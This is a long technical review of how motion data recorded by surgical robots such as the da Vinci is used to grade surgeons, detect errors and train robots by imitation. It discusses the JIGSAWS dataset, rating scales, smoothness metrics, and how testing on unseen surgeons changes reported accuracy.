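# What surgeons' motion data reveals about learning safe behavior from experts

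## What a surgical robot records and how surgeons are graded

In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient, and moves two hand controllers. Motorized arms at the operating table repeat the movements with thin instruments that enter the body through small cuts. Engineers call this teleoperation. The computer must measure the surgeon's hand movements to move the instruments, so it can also store the measurements. The most widely used machine is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. R&D World reported in 2026 that hospitals had more than 12,000 Intuitive systems and that surgeons had used the company's technology in over 20.4 million procedures.

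Researchers first used these records to grade surgeons and look for mistakes. More recently, they have used them to train robots to perform parts of an operation on their own. This training assumes that a record of an expert's movements during a safe operation contains at least some of what made it safe.

### The data stream

*The da Vinci Research Interface*, by Intuitive engineers DiMaio and Hasser (2008), lists the data a da Vinci robot can send to an outside computer. Between 10 and 100 times a second, the robot transmits the angle and speed of its joints, along with the position, orientation and velocity of each instrument tip, the camera and both hand controllers. These measurements are called kinematic data. The robot also reports events at the console, such as when the surgeon presses a pedal or moves their head into or out of the viewer. The clutch pedal disconnects the hand controllers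 from the instruments so that the surgeon can return the controllers to a comfortable position. Distance measured at the hand controllers therefore includes some movement that did not move the instruments, unless the clutch signal is used to exclude it.

Much of the published work on surgical motion uses one small public dataset, the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set (JIGSAWS), which Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive produced together. A 2023 systematic review, *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence*, found that 21 of the 50 studies it covered used JIGSAWS.

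*Motion analysis of the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set* (Lefor, Harada and colleagues, 2020) describes recordings of eight right-handed people using a da Vinci robot for three bench-top exercises: suturing, tying knots and passing a needle through rings. Each person was meant to do every exercise five times, but some recordings were corrupted, leaving 39 trials of suturing, 36 of knot-tying and 28 of needle passing (a trial is one recorded performance by one person). The robot logged 76 numbers thirty times a second, 19 for each of the two hand controllers and two instruments: three for position, nine for orientation, three for velocity, three for rotational velocity and one for the gripper's angle. The recordings last about three hours in total. The average times in the 2020 paper add up to about two hours and forty minutes, while *MiDAS* (Weerasinghe, Roodabeh and colleagues,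 2026) gives about 206 minutes. The collection also includes video, a skill score for each trial, and labels that divide the motion into gestures, which are short purposeful actions such as pushing a needle through tissue.

Participants classed themselves by their hours of robotic experience, and "expert" meant only more than 100 hours. There were two experts, two intermediates, and four novices with under 10 hours. The exercises were also simple. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention* points out that the camera never moves, the order of steps is fixed in advance, and a suturing trial lasts only about a minute and a half. A bench-top model also doesn't bleed and has no nerves or arteries to avoid.

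### Who can obtain the data

Three hours of public recordings is very little beside 20 million procedures, and much of the gap exists because the manufacturer controls the data stream. Under the terms that DiMaio and Hasser set out in 2008, a research group had to sign a legal agreement covering confidentiality and the rights to anything it developed from the data. An Intuitive engineer then came to switch on the interface. One of the company's four criteria for choosing partners was that the proposed research should complement its own. The interface was read-only for safety, so researchers could use it to observe the robot but not to control it.

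D'Ettorre, Mariani and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Surgical Robotics Research*, judged that these arrangements inevitably restricted how many people could contribute to the field. Their review covers the main remedy, the da Vinci Research Kit, which Johns Hopkins, Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Intuitive launched in 2012. The kit turns retired first-generation da Vincis into laboratory machines with open electronics. Researchers can read the data and command the arms, but the kit doesn't give them access to records of hospital operations. By the time of the review, 40 research centers had joined, and the authors counted 296 publications, 81 of them on automation.

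Those records remain hard to get. Weerasinghe and colleagues still called access to proprietary robot data "a major barrier" in 2026. They worked around it by putting magnetic sensors on the hand controllers, a depth camera above the console and pressure sensors on the pedals. Software trained on these outside measurements recognized surgical gestures about as well as software trained on a robot's own data. Some hospital groups have obtained logs from other manufacturers' machines, such as the Japanese Hinotori. Intuitive also seems to be making data easier to get. One research group recruiting surgeons for a *Multi-Institutional Study* of hernia and gallbladder operations asks owners of the newest model, the da Vinci 5, to export data from the company's app.

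The restrictions have affected where the evidence comes from. The 2023 review found that 92% of the datasets came from a single center, and some of the studies with the richest data come from Intuitive's staff.

### What a rater looks at

Motion data must be compared with something, usually a human judgment. An experienced observer watches a performance, live or on video, and fills in a rating scale. The best-known scale in general surgery is OSATS, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills. The version in JIGSAWS has six items, each scored from 1 to 5: respect for tissue, suture and needle handling, time and motion, flow of the operation, overall performance, and quality of the final product. Totals range from 6 to 30.

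The usual scale for robotic surgery is GEARS. Goh, Goldfarb and colleagues describe it in *Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills*. They built it by breaking robotic procedures down into basic elements with the help of expert surgeons, then tested it during prostate removals. It too has six items marked out of five, with written descriptions for points on the scale. The items are depth perception, bimanual dexterity (how well the two hands work together), efficiency, force sensitivity, autonomy (how far the surgeon manages without help) and control of the robot.

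*Global assessment of surgical skills (GASS)* (2023), which introduced a competing scale, notes that studies of OSATS have reported trouble getting raters to agree. Ratings also do not always rise with experience. In the JIGSAWS suturing exercise, the two self-declared experts averaged 16.3 points and the novices 17.5.

The GASS paper also notes that none of the established scales it reviewed, including OSATS and GEARS, explicitly classes a surgeon's skills as safe or unsafe. Some items reflect safety indirectly. For example, a rater who gives a low mark for "respect for tissue" has probably seen the surgeon pull too hard. But that mark goes into a total, where high marks for speed and fluency can offset it, so two surgeons who each score 22 points may differ greatly in how likely they are to hurt a patient.

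### Measures computed from motion

Software grades surgeons by calculation instead of observation. The definitions below follow *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* (Ueki, Hara and colleagues, 2026), which uses only the positions of the surgeon's hands. For example, a short trace of one hand might contain four positions in millimeters, recorded one second apart: (0, 0, 0), (3, 4, 0), (3, 4, 12) and (3, 4, 12). The hand moves 5 mm, then 12 mm, then stays still. The duration T is three seconds, and the speeds are 5, 12 and 0 mm per second.

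| Measure | Formula | Value for this trace |
|---|---|---|
| Path length, L | sum of the distances √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²) between neighboring points | 5 + 12 + 0 = 17 mm |
| Mean speed | L / T | 17 / 3 = 5.7 mm/s |
| Speed variation | standard deviation of speed / mean speed | 4.9 / 5.7 = 0.87 |
| Dwell time | share of readings with speed below 2 mm/s | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Velocity-peak density | number of peaks in speed / T | 1 / 3 = 0.33 per second |
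| Dimensionless jerk, DJ | √(½ · mean(jerk²) · T⁵ / L²) | √(½ · 601 · 243 / 289) = 15.9 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and computing one value requires four positions. Here the jerk is 24.5 mm/s³, and its square is 601. A hand that keeps stopping and starting produces more jerk than one that moves smoothly. Raw jerk also depends on a movement's duration and distance, so researchers scale it by both to compare movements of different sizes.

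The units in the last row's formula, as Ueki and colleagues print it, don't fully cancel, leaving "per square root of a second". The usual version, as in *Optimized Sensorimotor Activation Enhances the Control of Goal-Directed Aiming*, adds up squared jerk over the whole movement instead of averaging it. With an average, the formula needs T⁶ instead of T⁵, and the trace would then score 27.5. Values from the printed and usual versions can't be compared.

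A bigger problem than the exponent is that, over a long stretch of surgery, dimensionless jerk partly measures duration. If a surgeon repeats the same movements for twice as long, average squared jerk stays the same, but the duration T and path length L both double. The score then rises by a factor of 2.8 under the printed formula and 4 under the corrected one, even though the movements are just as smooth. Ueki and colleagues also say that reliable jerk measurements need 30 to 60 positions per second. Their Hinotori logs hold only one per second, so they treat their jerk results as exploratory.

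All of these measures have to be interpreted in light of the task. In *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015) distinguish stop-and-start movement caused by poor control from that caused by the task, which may require a change of direction or a halt. They therefore warn against comparing smoothness across different tasks. In an operation the two causes are hard to tell apart. A pause to make sure that a structure is not the ureter counts toward dwell time in the same way as a pause because the surgeon has forgotten the next step. Peak density is also ambiguous. Researchers who study arm movement interpret extra peaks in speed as a sign of clumsiness, but in the operations Ueki and colleagues studied, the more qualified surgeons had more peaks per second.

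### Testing on people the model has not seen

A typical study trains a program on such measures, or on the raw motion, to distinguish experts from novices. The program's measured accuracy depends heavily on which recordings the researchers hold back for testing.

Most JIGSAWS studies use leave-one-supertrial-out cross-validation. The researchers set aside, for example, everyone's third trial, train the model on the other trials and test it on the third ones, then repeat this for each trial number. The training data therefore includes other trials by every person in the test set. In leave-one-user-out, they set aside all of one person's trials, train on everyone else's, and test on the ones they set aside.

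The difference matters because a model can learn to recognize a surgeon's habits without learning anything about expertise. Suppose one of the two JIGSAWS experts always turns the left wrist in a peculiar way. Four of that person's trials go into the training set with the label "expert", and the fifth goes into the test set. A model that has only linked the wrist movement to the label will classify the fifth trial correctly.

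Ueki and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They had 98 prostate operations by 16 surgeons, and they scored their models by AUC: the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen expert case above a randomly chosen non-expert one, with 0.5 meaning a guess. A model using 25 motion measures reached 0.888 when cases by the same surgeon could fall on both sides of the split. On surgeons it had never seen, it fell to 0.571. (Simpler models with only three measures held up better.)

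Leave-one-user-out also has drawbacks. *Video-based formative and summative assessment of surgical tasks using deep learning* observes that it doesn't show how a model handles new recordings of someone it was trained on, which a teacher following one trainee would want to know. In JIGSAWS, leaving out one self-declared expert leaves only one other expert to learn from, so a poor result may reflect the size of the dataset more than the method. Leave-one-user-out is still the relevant test for a claim about surgeons in general. The abbreviation LOSO can mislead, since some papers use it for leave-one-supertrial-out and others for leave-one-surgeon-out, which is the same as leave-one-user-out and is the stricter test.

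### From grading surgeons to training robots

The same recordings can be used to train a robot. In robot learning, a policy is the rule that turns the robot's observations, such as a camera image and the position of its arms, into its next movement. Imitation learning produces a policy from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task. In the simplest form, a program predicts the person's movement from the observation at each moment in the recording, then adjusts itself to reduce the average difference between its predictions and what the person did. The demonstrator doesn't have to be a surgeon. Weerasinghe and colleagues describe a recent imitation learning dataset in which two research assistants without clinical roles drove the robot for about 20 hours of clipping and cutting on pig tissue.

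Researchers can add other information to the demonstrations. A process signal describes how someone did the task, such as the motion itself, a skill score, or a flag on an error. An outcome signal describes the result, such as whether the join between two organs leaked. The two overlap somewhat, since OSATS is a process scale but includes an item on the final product. Process signals are appealing largely because outcome signals arrive late and depend on the patient as well as the surgeon, and because serious complications are rare.

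A motion trace shows what an expert did, but safety also depends on what the expert noticed and chose to avoid. A surgeon might see a faint blue line under the tissue, take it for a vein, and place the needle four millimeters to the left. The kinematic record shows only where the needle went. Video may show the blue line, but nothing in the recording marks it as the reason for the placement. A policy that imitates the movement might learn the connection between the line and the placement from many such cases, or it might learn to place needles slightly to the left whether or not a vein is there.

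One result suggests that motion measures can miss much of what makes a surgeon an expert. In *How to Bring Surgery to the Next Level* (2020), Brown, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, all Intuitive employees, compared surgeons who had each performed more than 1,000 robotic procedures with the company's training specialists. The specialists are not surgeons and would not be allowed to operate on a patient, but they have 300 to 600 hours of practice on robots and teach the introductory course. Across 43 measures of motion and robot use, in exercises on pigs, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. They had only seven to nine recordings of each exercise from these experienced users, so they could easily have missed a real difference, and the specialists taught these exercises for a living. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out aspects of clinical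 judgment, which they think surgeons can pick up from watching the video.

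## How well motion separates skilled from unskilled surgeons in laboratory tasks

By the most common test, programs that grade surgeons from their movements do very well on JIGSAWS, the public set of bench-top recordings. Several are more than 90% accurate, and a few reach 100%. Accuracy drops, sometimes below that of a crude guess, when researchers test a program on people whose recordings it was not trained on.

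### From hand-built features to neural networks

Early programs used measurements that researchers had to choose in advance. Fard, Ameri and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, trained a classifier on features of the suturing recordings such as completion time, path length and speed. Trainees can at least understand features like these.

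Zia and Essa (2017), in *Automated Surgical Skill Assessment in RMIS Training*, used the predictability of a surgeon's motion to assess skill, because experienced surgeons tend to move more fluently than beginners. Their measure was approximate entropy. The program takes one channel of a recording, such as the height of the left hand, finds pairs of moments when the readings are close, and checks how often the next readings are close too. If that happens a fraction *p* of the time, the approximate entropy is roughly −ln *p*. A hand with *p* = 0.9 scores about 0.11, and a less predictable hand with *p* = 0.5 scores about 0.69. Zia and Essa computed this for all 76 channels, using six different definitions of "close". They also tried features based on the motion's low frequencies (its slow oscillations) and on its "texture", which they computed by comparing different moments of a recording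 with each other.

To classify a new trial, the program found the most similar trial in the training set and copied its label (novice, intermediate or expert). The table gives the percentage of trials it classified correctly, first under leave-one-supertrial-out and then under leave-one-user-out. The last row gives the score for calling every trial in the dataset "novice".

| Features | Suturing | Knot-tying | Needle passing |
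|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate entropy | 100 → 88.2 | 99.9 → 77.4 | 100 → 85.7 |
| Low frequencies (cosine transform) | 100 → 64.7 | 99.7 → 54.8 | 99.9 → 35.7 |
| Texture | 99.7 → 35.3 | 99.6 → 32.3 | 99.9 → 57.1 |
| Always "novice" | 49 | 44 | 39 |

All three kinds of feature look almost perfect under leave-one-supertrial-out, which holds out one trial from each surgeon. When all of one surgeon's trials are held out instead, approximate entropy still does well, but the other two sometimes do worse than calling everyone a novice. This harder test removes about five suturing trials rather than about eight, so it leaves more data for training, although Zia and Essa attribute the drop to having less. But its training data include no other trials by the surgeon being tested. When such trials are included, a program that copies the label of the most similar trial will often pick one by the same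 surgeon, which always has the right label.

Zia and Essa also tried to predict the expert's rating of each trial. They measured accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted scores put the trials in the same order as the expert's and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Averaged over the three exercises, their best combination of features reached a correlation of 0.61 for the total score under leave-one-supertrial-out and 0.41 on people left out of training.

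Neural networks can learn features from raw motion, which removes the need to choose them by hand. Wang and Majewicz Fey (2018), in *Deep Learning with Convolutional Neural Network for Objective Skill Evaluation*, trained such a network on recordings cut into overlapping two-second windows. They gave every window the label of its whole trial, which turned about a hundred trials into more than 16,000 training examples. With skill levels based on the expert's ratings, the network classified 92.5% of windows correctly in suturing, 95.4% in needle passing and 91.3% in knot-tying. With levels based on hours of practice, the accuracies for the same three tasks were 93.4%, 89.8% and 84.9%.

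If two seconds of motion are enough to reveal a surgeon's skill, a program could give useful feedback during an exercise. But these results come from leave-one-supertrial-out testing, which trains the network on other trials by the same surgeons, so it may have been recognizing the surgeons rather than their skill. That risk is greatest for the labels based on hours of experience, because each person has the same label in every trial. Cutting the recordings into short clips doesn't reduce the risk, since there are still only eight people.

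### Testing on unseen surgeons

Zheng and Majewicz-Fey, in *Transformer-based Automated Skill Assessment and Interpretation in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, used the stricter test, holding out one person at a time. They used hand-controller motion from the suturing exercise to train a transformer, a type of network that compares every moment of a recording with every other. The model classified 80% of the trials correctly.

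The model classified every trial correctly for all four novices and both experts. It got two of five trials right for one intermediate and none for the other, and it labeled all eight missed trials "expert". Because it was either right every time or wrong every time for seven of the eight people, five trials by one person provide much less evidence than one trial by each of five people. The model was right on most trials for six of the eight people, whereas calling everyone a novice would be right for four. The 95% confidence interval for six out of eight is about 35% to 97%.

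### Hours of practice against expert ratings

The labels in that experiment depend only on hours of practice. Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, compared these self-reported levels with the scores that an experienced surgeon gave each trial, out of a possible 30. The averages were:

| Exercise | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
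|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | 17.5 | 25.1 | 16.3 |
| Needle passing | 16.0 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Knot-tying | 10.7 | 17.1 | 17.7 |

Novices, intermediates and experts each ranked first in one exercise, and in needle passing novices ranked first and experts last. Hendricks and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and experts in suturing, but intermediates scored significantly higher than both. Their statistical tests treat each trial as independent, but the ten expert trials come from only two people, so the significant results are weaker evidence than they appear.

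Zheng and Majewicz-Fey's model never confused novices with experts in suturing, even though the surgeon who watched the videos rated the two groups about the same. Practice had apparently changed how the experts moved without improving their ratings. Lefor and colleagues found further evidence of this in the suturing trials, where novices and experts differed in completion time and in how far and how often the left hand moved. The ratings also make the model's eight mistakes look less like errors, because the two people it labeled "expert" despite their having fewer than 100 hours scored far higher on suturing than the real experts.

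There are several possible reasons why the hours and ratings disagree. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been at a disadvantage because they couldn't move the camera, as they would in an operation, or that the exercises were too simple and artificial to draw on their experience. The ratings could also be inaccurate, since they came from one person, who may not have been used to judging bench-top exercises. But that rater didn't know who was operating, and some features of the instruments' motion correlated with the scores in all three exercises, so the ratings are unlikely to be pure noise.

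Many other studies have the same problem. *Systematic review of machine learning applications using nonoptical motion tracking in surgery* covers 32 studies of skill assessment. Many defined skill by hours or years of experience, by the number of operations performed, or by whether someone was a student, a resident or a qualified surgeon, while eleven used a rating scale. In two of the studies, novices whom the program had "misclassified" as experts did have expert-level skill. In such cases, a program that matched the labels perfectly would have measured skill less accurately.

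Expert ratings are a better target than labels for measuring the quality of the work, and a trainee can learn more from them. Quarez, Modat and colleagues (2024), in *ReCAP*, built a network that scores each 2.5-second segment of motion on the six items of the rating scale and then averages the segment scores. Its rank correlation with the total rating was between 0.83 and 0.88 for the three exercises. That is much higher than Zia and Essa's 0.61, but Quarez and colleagues tested only under leave-one-supertrial-out. They also chose their model's settings by its average performance on the test recordings, whereas Zia and Essa used only training data. Quarez and colleagues describe their approach as normal practice in this literature, but it inflates a model's results because the chosen settings are partly the ones that happen to suit those recordings.

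### Motion compared with video

In *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026) compared motion data with video under both tests. They trained seven networks to predict the six item scores for JIGSAWS suturing. Two used only motion, three used only video, and two used both. The motion data described the distance between the hands, how fast that distance changed, and how fast each hand moved and turned. All seven took short windows of the recording as input so they could score a trainee during the exercise.

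The networks also differed in how they handled time. An LSTM, unlike a transformer, processes a recording step by step and keeps a memory of what came before. Most of the video networks passed each frame through a CNN, a network designed for images, and then fed the output into an LSTM or a transformer. The simplest used a CNN without either. The table shows each network's rank correlation with the expert's ratings, averaged over the six items.

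| Network | Input | Leave-one-supertrial-out | Leave-one-user-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Motion | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | Motion | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| CNN | Video | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| CNN + LSTM | Video | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Video | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Two LSTMs | Both | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Two transformers | Both | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Networks using video outperformed those using motion data in most comparisons. On people not seen in training, the best video network scored 0.84 and the better motion network scored 0.61. The motion-only transformer could not rank people it hadn't trained on. Its typical error was about one point on the five-point scale, compared with 0.55 points for the best video network.

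The networks also rank differently on the two tests. The plain CNN came first in leave-one-supertrial-out, at 0.90, but sixth out of seven on unseen people, behind the motion-only LSTM. Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that combining motion and video consistently gave the best real-time predictions, but on unseen people the best video-only network beat both of the combined ones. The differences among the networks in the middle of the table are too small to mean much with only eight people.

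The item on the rating scale closest to safety is "respect for tissue". On unseen people, the best video network had its lowest correlation on this item, 0.73, compared with 0.81 to 0.93 on the other five. The motion-only LSTM reached 0.52. Combining video and motion helped on this item, with the paired LSTMs reaching 0.81, the highest of any network. Motion may therefore add something about the handling of tissue that video alone misses, although this is one item out of six and the same network did worse on the others.

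### Pulling the suture

Hu and colleagues also plotted how the predicted scores changed during a trial. In these plots, the motion network's score often jumped while the video network's score fell as the surgeon pulled the suture through.

The paper's explanation is that a pull is a long, fairly smooth movement, and the motion network has learned to link smoothness with skill. In the video, the thread drags the artificial skin along, sometimes far enough to risk tearing it. One picture in the paper shows a tear as the needle comes out.

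The motion network has no reliable way to detect the tear, because the JIGSAWS motion data contains nothing about force or the tissue. If two surgeons pull ten centimeters of thread along the same path at the same speed, their motion records could be nearly identical even if one thread slides freely and the other catches and stretches the tissue. Given enough examples, a network might learn to use indirect signs, such as a slight slowing when the thread catches, but a surgeon who pulls straight through the resistance won't slow down. In this situation, a score that rewards smoothness would favor the more dangerous pull.

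The observation is suggestive, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it formally. They plotted two representative trials and described a recurring pattern without counting how often it occurred. The dataset has only one set of ratings per trial, so it has no scores for individual pulls and no independent record of when the tissue was under too much strain. They also didn't check whether the video network's output depended on the tissue, which they could have done by hiding the tissue in the images. They recommend that surgeons rate every ten seconds of a recording, which would allow a proper test.

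When Zheng and Majewicz-Fey's transformer classified novices and experts from motion, it gave less weight to pulling the suture than to any other gesture. Novices and experts may pull the suture in similar ways, but the weights inside a transformer are only a rough guide to what determines its classifications.

### Training on one skill level

Hu and colleagues also asked which surgeons' recordings are most useful for training. They trained a separate network for each score from 1 to 5, using trials that received that score on at least one of three items: respect for tissue, suture and needle handling, or time and motion. They then tested each network on trials with the same score on all three.

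Networks trained on trials scored 1 did worst, especially on skilled performances. Networks trained on trials scored 5 did well on other highly rated trials but worse on less skilled ones. In general, training on a neighboring score worked best. For example, on trials rated 3 on all three items, the motion network trained on 4s had the smallest error, followed by those trained on 2s, 5s and 1s. Hu and colleagues conclude that skilled performances contain more information, perhaps because skilled people suture more consistently.

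Some of this pattern may come from the scoring. A network trained mostly on low marks will tend to give low marks, so its error will be large on any good performance. The average suturing mark in JIGSAWS is a little above 3, so marks from a network trained on 1s will tend to be further from the average than marks from one trained on 5s. The training sets also overlapped, because a trial with marks of 4, 4 and 5 counted toward both the 4s and the 5s. Hu and colleagues warn that some of their findings may be specific to such a small dataset.

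These networks rated skill, and none of them controlled a robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot should learn only from the best surgeons. A robot has to choose what to do next, including after something has gone wrong, and highly rated trials may contain few examples of recovery.

### Moving between tasks

Most of these programs are trained and tested on a single exercise. A task-blind model is instead trained on several exercises together, without labels showing which exercise each recording comes from. If it still grades people well, it has presumably learned something about skill that the exercises share. Quarez and colleagues trained one network on all three JIGSAWS exercises, and its average correlation with the six item scores was 0.58, almost as high as the 0.59 average for their three separate networks.

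That network had still trained on every exercise it was tested on. Hendricks and colleagues propose a harder test called leave-one-task-out, in which a program learns from two exercises and is tested on the third. It would show whether a score learned from suturing and knot-tying also works for needle passing. But the same eight people did all three exercises, so a program could again succeed by recognizing the person. A convincing test would have to leave out both the exercise and the person, which would leave very little data in JIGSAWS.

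Hendricks and colleagues also looked for a simple measure that works for every exercise. They suggest that confident surgeons switch quickly into their next movement and use a wide range of accelerations. Their measure multiplies the size of the average acceleration, |mean(*a*)|, by the standard deviation of the acceleration. For the instrument whose figures they list, the measure rises with the rating in all three exercises, apart from one step in needle passing.

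The first half of this formula, average acceleration, is hard to interpret. It equals the change in velocity between the start and end of a recording, divided by the duration, so it is close to zero for any trial that begins and ends with the instrument nearly still. The values Hendricks and colleagues list are indeed thousands of times smaller than the standard deviations, or nearly that. The standard deviation is easier to link to confidence, but it rises at every step only in knot-tying. Hendricks and colleagues also warn against using the measure as a goal, since someone who tried to maximize it would probably operate badly.

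### What eight people on a bench can show

JIGSAWS is enough to show that motion contains some information about experience and about how an expert rates a performance. It can also be used to identify weak methods, because there is little reason to expect a program to work in a hospital if it can't rank eight people doing a fixed exercise under a fixed camera.

The dataset includes too few people to show how accurate a program would be for surgeons in general, and more trials by the same people wouldn't fix this. High accuracy on bench tasks also doesn't carry over to living tissue. *Multimodal deep learning for objective skill assessment in robot-assisted vesico-urethral anastomosis*, which studied surgeons joining the bladder to the urethra in animal tissue, warns against comparing its results with the 90%-plus accuracies from plastic models. Real tissue stretches and varies, and the surgeon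 has to carry out many steps in a row.

Researchers have increasingly turned to video. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a review of 92 studies, found that 63% used video and about 20% used motion alone. Motion may still be worth adding where it is available. *Capturing relationships between suturing sub-skills to improve automatic suturing assessment* tested a program on data from five institutions, leaving each out of training in turn. Adding the instruments' motion to the video raised the average AUC across six suturing skills from 0.67 to 0.70. The largest gain, from 0.52 to 0.59, was for the angle at which the surgeon held the needle. Video alone did slightly better for the smoothness of needle driving, at 0.88 against 0.86, although one might expect motion data to help most there.

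## What motion data shows about surgical errors

A skill score rates a whole performance rather than the individual errors within it, and skilled surgeons make errors too. *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery* (Boal, Reali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed video of 30 operations. The median score on a version of the GEARS rating scale was 32 out of 35, yet the median number of errors per operation was 13, excluding instrument clashes and needles held out of view.

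Operations with more errors tended to get lower ratings, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.77 depending on the counting method. A low rating is therefore a fair sign of more errors, but it doesn't show when they happened or how serious they were.

### A rubric for bench-top errors

Most research on detecting errors from motion uses the JIGSAWS recordings of suturing and needle passing. *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (Hutchinson, Li and colleagues, 2021) added error labels to these recordings. An executional error is a failure to carry out a motion, such as needing three tries to push the needle through. A procedural error is a step left out or done in the wrong order, even if the surgeon performs each step correctly.

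Two or three annotators watched the video of each gesture to find executional errors. In every gesture, they looked for multiple attempts, a dropped needle, or a tool out of view. They checked for a badly held needle only in the two gestures where the surgeon is adjusting it. In the standard grip, the needle is held half to two-thirds of the way from its tip, perpendicular to the jaws. When the surgeon pushes the needle through tissue, "multiple attempts" also includes failing to follow the needle's curve, because the two errors are hard to tell apart.

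The table shows how many examples of each gesture contained an error. The totals include some rarer gestures.

| Gesture | Main error in suturing | Suturing | Needle passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the needle | Multiple attempts | 8 of 29 (28%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Positioning the needle | Multiple attempts | 22 of 166 (13%) | 55 of 117 (47%) |
| Pushing the needle through | Multiple attempts or off the curve | 82 of 164 (50%) | 17 of 111 (15%) |
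| Passing the needle between hands | Needle held badly | 71 of 119 (60%) | 23 of 83 (28%) |
| Pulling the suture | Out of view | 121 of 163 (74%) | 46 of 112 (41%) |
| Orienting the needle | Needle held badly | 28 of 48 (58%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| All gestures | | 345 of 750 (46%) | 159 of 513 (31%) |

Many of these errors would not endanger a patient. In suturing, 120 of the 121 faulty pulls involved a tool moving out of the camera's view, and the participants couldn't move the camera to follow it. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that pulling the thread hand over hand would have kept the tools in view.

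To find procedural errors, a program flagged any gesture that wasn't allowed to follow the one before it, according to a diagram of the accepted orders. In suturing, the self-declared experts made 11 procedural errors in 10 trials, the intermediates made 2 in 10, and the novices made 23 in 19. In needle passing, the experts made 11 in 9 trials and the novices made 7 in 11.

Some of the experts' "errors" were probably matters of style. One expert often went straight from tightening the suture to dropping it, a harmless habit that nobody else had, while the novices' deviations followed no pattern. A program that compares everyone with the standard sequence would flag that habit as an error every time.

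Executional errors tracked experience better, but only in suturing, where the three groups clearly differed in how many they made. Needle passing showed no such pattern, although trials with low expert ratings contained more errors than trials with high ones.

### Which errors left a trace

Hutchinson and colleagues labeled errors from video, then checked whether the errors could also be detected in the motion data. They compared pairs of recordings of the same gesture using dynamic time warping, which stretches one recording in time to line it up with another and measures the distance that remains. If an error changes the motion, a faulty recording should differ from normal ones more than normal ones differ from each other. They compared these two sets of distances using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both sets have the same distribution.

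Several errors were easy to see in the motion data. When someone failed to pick up the needle, the gripper opened and closed a second time. When someone pushed the needle badly while suturing, it moved sideways instead of rotating along its curve, which could tear tissue in a patient. When a tool left the camera view during a pull, the left instrument ended farther out.

Errors in passing the needle between hands barely showed in the motion data, even though 60% of the suturing examples contained an error. The divergence was below 0.6 for every measurement. The most common error was the needle's position or angle in the gripper, and the robot records only the gripper's position. Yet the same error showed clearly when surgeons were orienting the needle, so the surgeon's movements can sometimes show a problem that the robot doesn't measure. These comparisons rest on few examples. In one rare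 gesture, a large divergence may have come from three unusual recordings out of 24.

Faulty gestures also generally lasted longer than normal ones, though for passing the needle the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Across suturing trials, the number of executional errors had a correlation of 0.84 with the trial's duration, so duration alone would predict much of the error count.

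### From a window of motion to an error probability

A detector has to find errors within a recording, so it examines a short window at a time. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) describes the latest system from the same research group, which follows the usual steps. Its motion input is the position, velocity and gripper angle of both instruments, 14 numbers in all, read five times a second. The system cuts the recording into two-second windows of ten readings, with a new window starting every 1.2 seconds. A window counts as erroneous if it contains any moment labeled as an error.

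A neural network estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that each window contains an error. Training adjusts the network to bring this estimate closer to 1 for erroneous windows and closer to 0 for normal ones. After training, the detector raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold, such as 0.5. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms.

Whether a motion is an error can depend on the gesture it belongs to. If a gripper closes, opens and closes again while the surgeon is reaching for the needle, it has probably missed, but the same motion might be fine during a handover. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) therefore uses two networks in sequence. The first identifies the gesture from a window of motion data, with 84% accuracy in suturing, and the window then goes to a second network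 trained only on that gesture.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of errors caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On JIGSAWS suturing, knowing the gesture raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.76. About 47% of the test samples were erroneous, so a detector that always raised the alarm would have a precision of about 0.47, a recall of 1 and an F1 of roughly 0.64.

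False alarms were common. When the researchers supplied the correct gesture, their best second-stage network caught 76% of erroneous samples but also flagged 27% of normal ones.

The second stage also worked much better for some gestures than others. Its AUC for telling erroneous samples from normal ones was 0.93 for pulling the suture and for passing the needle between hands. It was 0.50, no better than guessing, for positioning the needle. Yasar and Alemzadeh note that in both of the successful cases the common error was a tool going out of sight. With a fixed camera, a network can detect this error by learning where the edge of the picture is. (Their labels for needle passing differ from the later rubric, which may explain why Hutchinson and colleagues found so little trace there.)

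Alarms during suturing came 57 milliseconds late on average, but the standard deviation was about a second. Alarms for pushing the needle through tissue came 2.6 seconds late on average, which may be too late to prevent harm.

Their detector did better on a simulated robot moving blocks, with an F1 of 0.88. The researchers had created the errors in that task by altering the gripper angle and instrument position in the robot's commands, so the errors were in the motion data by design, unlike most mistakes a surgeon makes.

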